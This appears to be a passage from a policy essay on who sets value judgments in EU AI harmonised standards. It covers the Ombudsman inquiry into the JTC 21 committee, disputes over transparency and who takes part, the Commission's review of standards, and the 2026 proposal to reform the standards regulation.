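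In *Public.Resource.Org v Commission*, two non-profit organisations wanted free access to harmonised standards, including some on toy safety. The court ruled in March 2024 that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, because citizens need to read the law. The ruling covers finished standards. As the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* points out, the court did not decide whether the public may also see the minutes of drafting meetings or the names of attendees.

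The rulings make it harder to describe standards as private technical advice. They do not prohibit the EU from delegating value judgments to committees, and the court did not require those committees to be representative. It relied on the Commission to supervise them. The main issue in the dispute over AI became whether that supervision extends to value judgments.

### The complaint about the drafting committee

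Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on the EU, began questioning the European Commission about AI standards in December 2024. It asked whether a process without public minutes or a public list of participants allowed enough democratic control. The Commission replied in *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency was a key principle for standards organisations and that their code of conduct required participants to respect it.

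The Observatory then asked the Commission for the affiliations of the experts on JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee that drafts the AI standards. The Commission replied in August 2025 that it did not have them. Its officials can log in to the committee's online platform, but the platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, not who employs them.

By then the Observatory had complained to the Ombudsman, in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominated the work and that the Commission should apply rules like those for its own expert groups. In particular, it wanted

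- the affiliations of all the experts made public,
- consultants to declare their interests and name the clients they represent,
- the minutes and working documents published, and
- a better balance of interests on the committee.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September. Her letter, published as *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, accepted an important part of the critics' case. She wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "not only technical but also broader discretionary choices" about the appropriate level of safety and protection of rights.

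### Who sits on JTC 21

The Commission disputed the claim that industry dominates. It has no official statistics, but it cited a questionnaire that the committee's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half of the experts.

That is useful evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, but critics cannot check how many experts responded or how they described themselves, because the results are on a platform closed to outsiders. "Independent" could include a consultant whose largest client is a technology company, which is why the Observatory wanted consultants to name their clients. A headcount also does not measure influence over the text. An engineer whose employer pays for two days of drafting a week will usually have more influence than a volunteer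 who attends one meeting a month.

The committee's leadership is more varied than the complaint suggests. Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for the drafts on risk and quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the inclusiveness group. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and 5Rights, Equinet and Algorithm Audit also take part. The environmental coalition ECOS seems mostly to follow the work from a distance.

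The EU pays for some of this participation. Its average yearly grants are €1.65 million to SBS, €1.37 million to ANEC, €833,000 to ECOS and €366,000 to the trade unions, or about €4.2 million in total. This money has to cover every subject on which Europe writes standards, from toys to batteries. The Commission acknowledges that long procedures, high costs and a lack of specialist skills still make it difficult for these organisations to contribute.

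More money would help them, but it would not resolve disagreements among a wider group of participants. The committee works by consensus, so it usually drops proposals that meet sustained opposition. If trade unions and employers' groups both join the discussion of a maximum rejection gap for hiring tools, they will probably disagree about the figure, and the easiest compromise is to leave it out. Wider participation could therefore lead to better questions and more thorough tests, but fewer specified levels. In addition, the four funded organisations can comment on a draft, but national standards bodies vote on it.

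The Commission rejected the Observatory's proposed model. Members of the Commission's expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and it argued that this rule would exclude companies that make AI systems, along with their technical knowledge. That is a good reason not to copy the rule, but it doesn't justify keeping affiliations secret, since an expert from a large company can keep a seat and still disclose their employer. On disclosure, the Commission replied only that somebody would have to assess the effect on the business model of CEN and CENELEC, whose national members sell standards. Publishing working drafts might reduce those sales, but publishing a list of experts' employers almost certainly would not.

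### Whether the Commission can review a value judgment

In its reply, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the drafting and review the results. Seven officials, five of them from the AI Office, were then registered as non-voting observers on JTC 21. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. The Commission also rejected an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for the Act's quality management requirement because that standard relied on a fundamentally different understanding of risk.

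The European Commission has said it is "not empowered to interfere in the drafting of the standards on substance", provided that the standards follow EU law and match its essential requirements. This division of labour works well for most products. For example, a law might require a ladder to hold its user safely, engineers would decide how thick the rungs should be, and the Commission would check that the standard covers rungs.

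This arrangement works less well when the essential requirement is an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Suppose a standard let a hiring tool reject half of all qualified applicants. To decide whether the standard met the legal requirement, the Commission would have to judge whether that rate was appropriate, which is the question the standard was meant to settle. If the Commission approved the standard without forming a view on the rate, nobody with public authority would have considered it.

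The Commission's review criteria create a similar difficulty, because a harmonised standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices but should also avoid interpreting the law. A committee interprets the word "appropriate" if it writes "no more than 20%", and leaves room for choice if it tells each provider to set its own limit. prEN 18228 leaves a lot of room, since the two providers in the earlier example reached opposite verdicts on the same hiring tool. This approach can be defended on the grounds that the Act requires a risk management process and that a documented choice is not necessarily arbitrary.

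Under the criteria, the Commission must assess, before citing a standard, whether it guarantees a level of protection that meets the essential requirements. The Commission could therefore refuse to cite a risk standard for hiring that lets providers ignore wrongful rejections, and publish its reasons. The committee would still write the text, but the Commission, an accountable institution, would have decided what was unacceptable.

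### The Ombudsman's decision

Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the summary of her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and the standards undergo "meaningful substantive review" before the Commission approves them. She also noted the Commission's efforts to involve civil society.

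She was less satisfied with transparency. She stressed its importance for measures that play a key role in implementing EU laws, and encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to make the standards bodies more open. Her suggestions for doing so are not binding, and the Commission had already argued that it must refuse access to drafting documents because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

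The decision is a success for the Commission, since an independent official who initially had doubts inspected its internal reviews and accepted its account of them. This answers the charge that nobody supervises the committee, but it does not establish that a committee should choose levels of acceptable harm, because an inquiry into maladministration examines how an institution does its job, not whether legislators gave the job to the right people.

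### The case for the committees

Standards bodies have a better claim to make safety judgments than their critics sometimes allow. European standards have supplied the detail for EU product laws since 1985, and have always included decisions about acceptable risk, such as how much current may leak into a heart patient. People rarely complain that such limits lack democratic legitimacy, probably because the limits work.

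The procedure also gives outsiders chances to stop a bad standard, which they don't have when a company decides privately what risk is acceptable. Anyone can comment through a national standards body during the public enquiry. The quality management standard failed its first enquiry, and the committee had to revise it. After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can object that it does not fully satisfy the law, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

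Setting technical standards also takes expertise. Bisconti and Galisai argue that without shared standards, every provider would have to invent its own proof of compliance and every assessor would have to evaluate unfamiliar evidence. AI systems can give different answers to the same question, so even repeating a test requires agreement on how much variation to allow. Members of parliament are unlikely to write a good rule for this, and they would have to rewrite it as the technology changed.

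Standards are voluntary in law, as their defenders also point out, but Gornet and Maxwell think manufacturers find it difficult, if not impossible, to choose another route in practice, because they would then have to prove compliance themselves. A large company might afford that, but a firm with ten employees will usually follow the standard. Voluntary use also protects only providers, since a rejected job applicant has no choice about which standard the employer's software follows.

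### Why rights may be different

Product standards have mostly dealt with physical safety, and Gornet and Maxwell argue that their record there does not transfer to fundamental rights. They point out that the EU's 2012 regulation on standards mentions health, safety and the environment but not rights or ethics, and that nobody had previously used harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. In their view, technical standards cannot certify such compliance, because whether a right has been violated depends too much on context and must be decided by a court.

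For example, camera software that tracks people's movements might be lawful in the control room of a chemical plant, where a collapsed operator could endanger a town, but unlawful in a staff canteen. Laboratory tests would give the same results for both. A judge would ask what the employer was trying to achieve, whether a less intrusive method would have worked, and whether the benefit justified the intrusion. The provider cannot answer those questions before sale because it does not know where every customer will install the cameras.

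Safety also depends on context, since a ladder that is safe on a floor is dangerous on ice. Manufacturers deal with this by stating the intended use and warning against others, and a provider of tracking software could likewise exclude use in canteens. So the difference is partly one of degree. But people who disagree about whether a ladder is safe usually agree that falling off it is bad, whereas employers and workers may disagree about whether being watched in a control room is a harm.

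The argument is strongest against treating a CE mark, the label that shows a product complies with EU rules, as proof that a system respects people's rights, because discrimination and privacy law still apply to a system that follows a harmonised standard. It is weaker against standards that specify what providers should measure, since a court hearing a discrimination claim would benefit from reliable figures on whom the software rejected. Gornet and Maxwell themselves see an important role for standards in encouraging good practice.

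Another problem with their conclusion is that many violations will go undetected if only courts can decide what is acceptable, because courts act only after somebody has suffered harm and brought a case. Legislators can set some rules in advance even on questions of rights, as they did for biometric matches.

### The 2026 reform proposal

The Commission proposed a new regulation on standards in October 2026. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the main aim is to develop standards faster, and the Commission expects to cut the average time from six years to four. The regulation would set clearer deadlines, clarify when the Commission may use common specifications as a fallback, and let companies rely on interim documents until a full standard is finished. Other standards organisations could help with urgent or highly specialised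 work.

Four years would not be much of an improvement for AI, since the risk standard is forecast to be published just under four years after the Commission's original request. Tighter deadlines could also make consensus tracking more attractive, because a committee running out of time will tend to leave out the figures its members dispute.

Some of the proposals address the complaints about legitimacy. European and national standards bodies would have stronger duties to ensure that small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities can take part effectively, and would face new requirements on transparency and accountability. Free access to standards developed under EU law would become a written rule, in line with the court's judgments. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomes the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology,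 and expects open source communities to benefit. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), written with two other business groups and published on 3 December, supports the proposal's objectives but calls for stronger representation of small firms.

None of the measures EUbusiness describes determines which questions a committee may answer and which it must return to legislators. The clearer rules on common specifications come closest because they concern when the Commission can take over. But they provide for this mainly when standards are late, and a standard that arrives on time can still leave the provider to decide what risk is acceptable.

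The Parliament and the member states' governments still have to examine the proposal, and they could add a rule that every request for standards must list the value judgments involved and name who will make each one. For hiring tools, the committee could be asked to specify how to measure wrongful rejections, while the maximum gap between men and women is left to a common specification. The Commission could probably start doing this under the present rules, because it already writes the requests.
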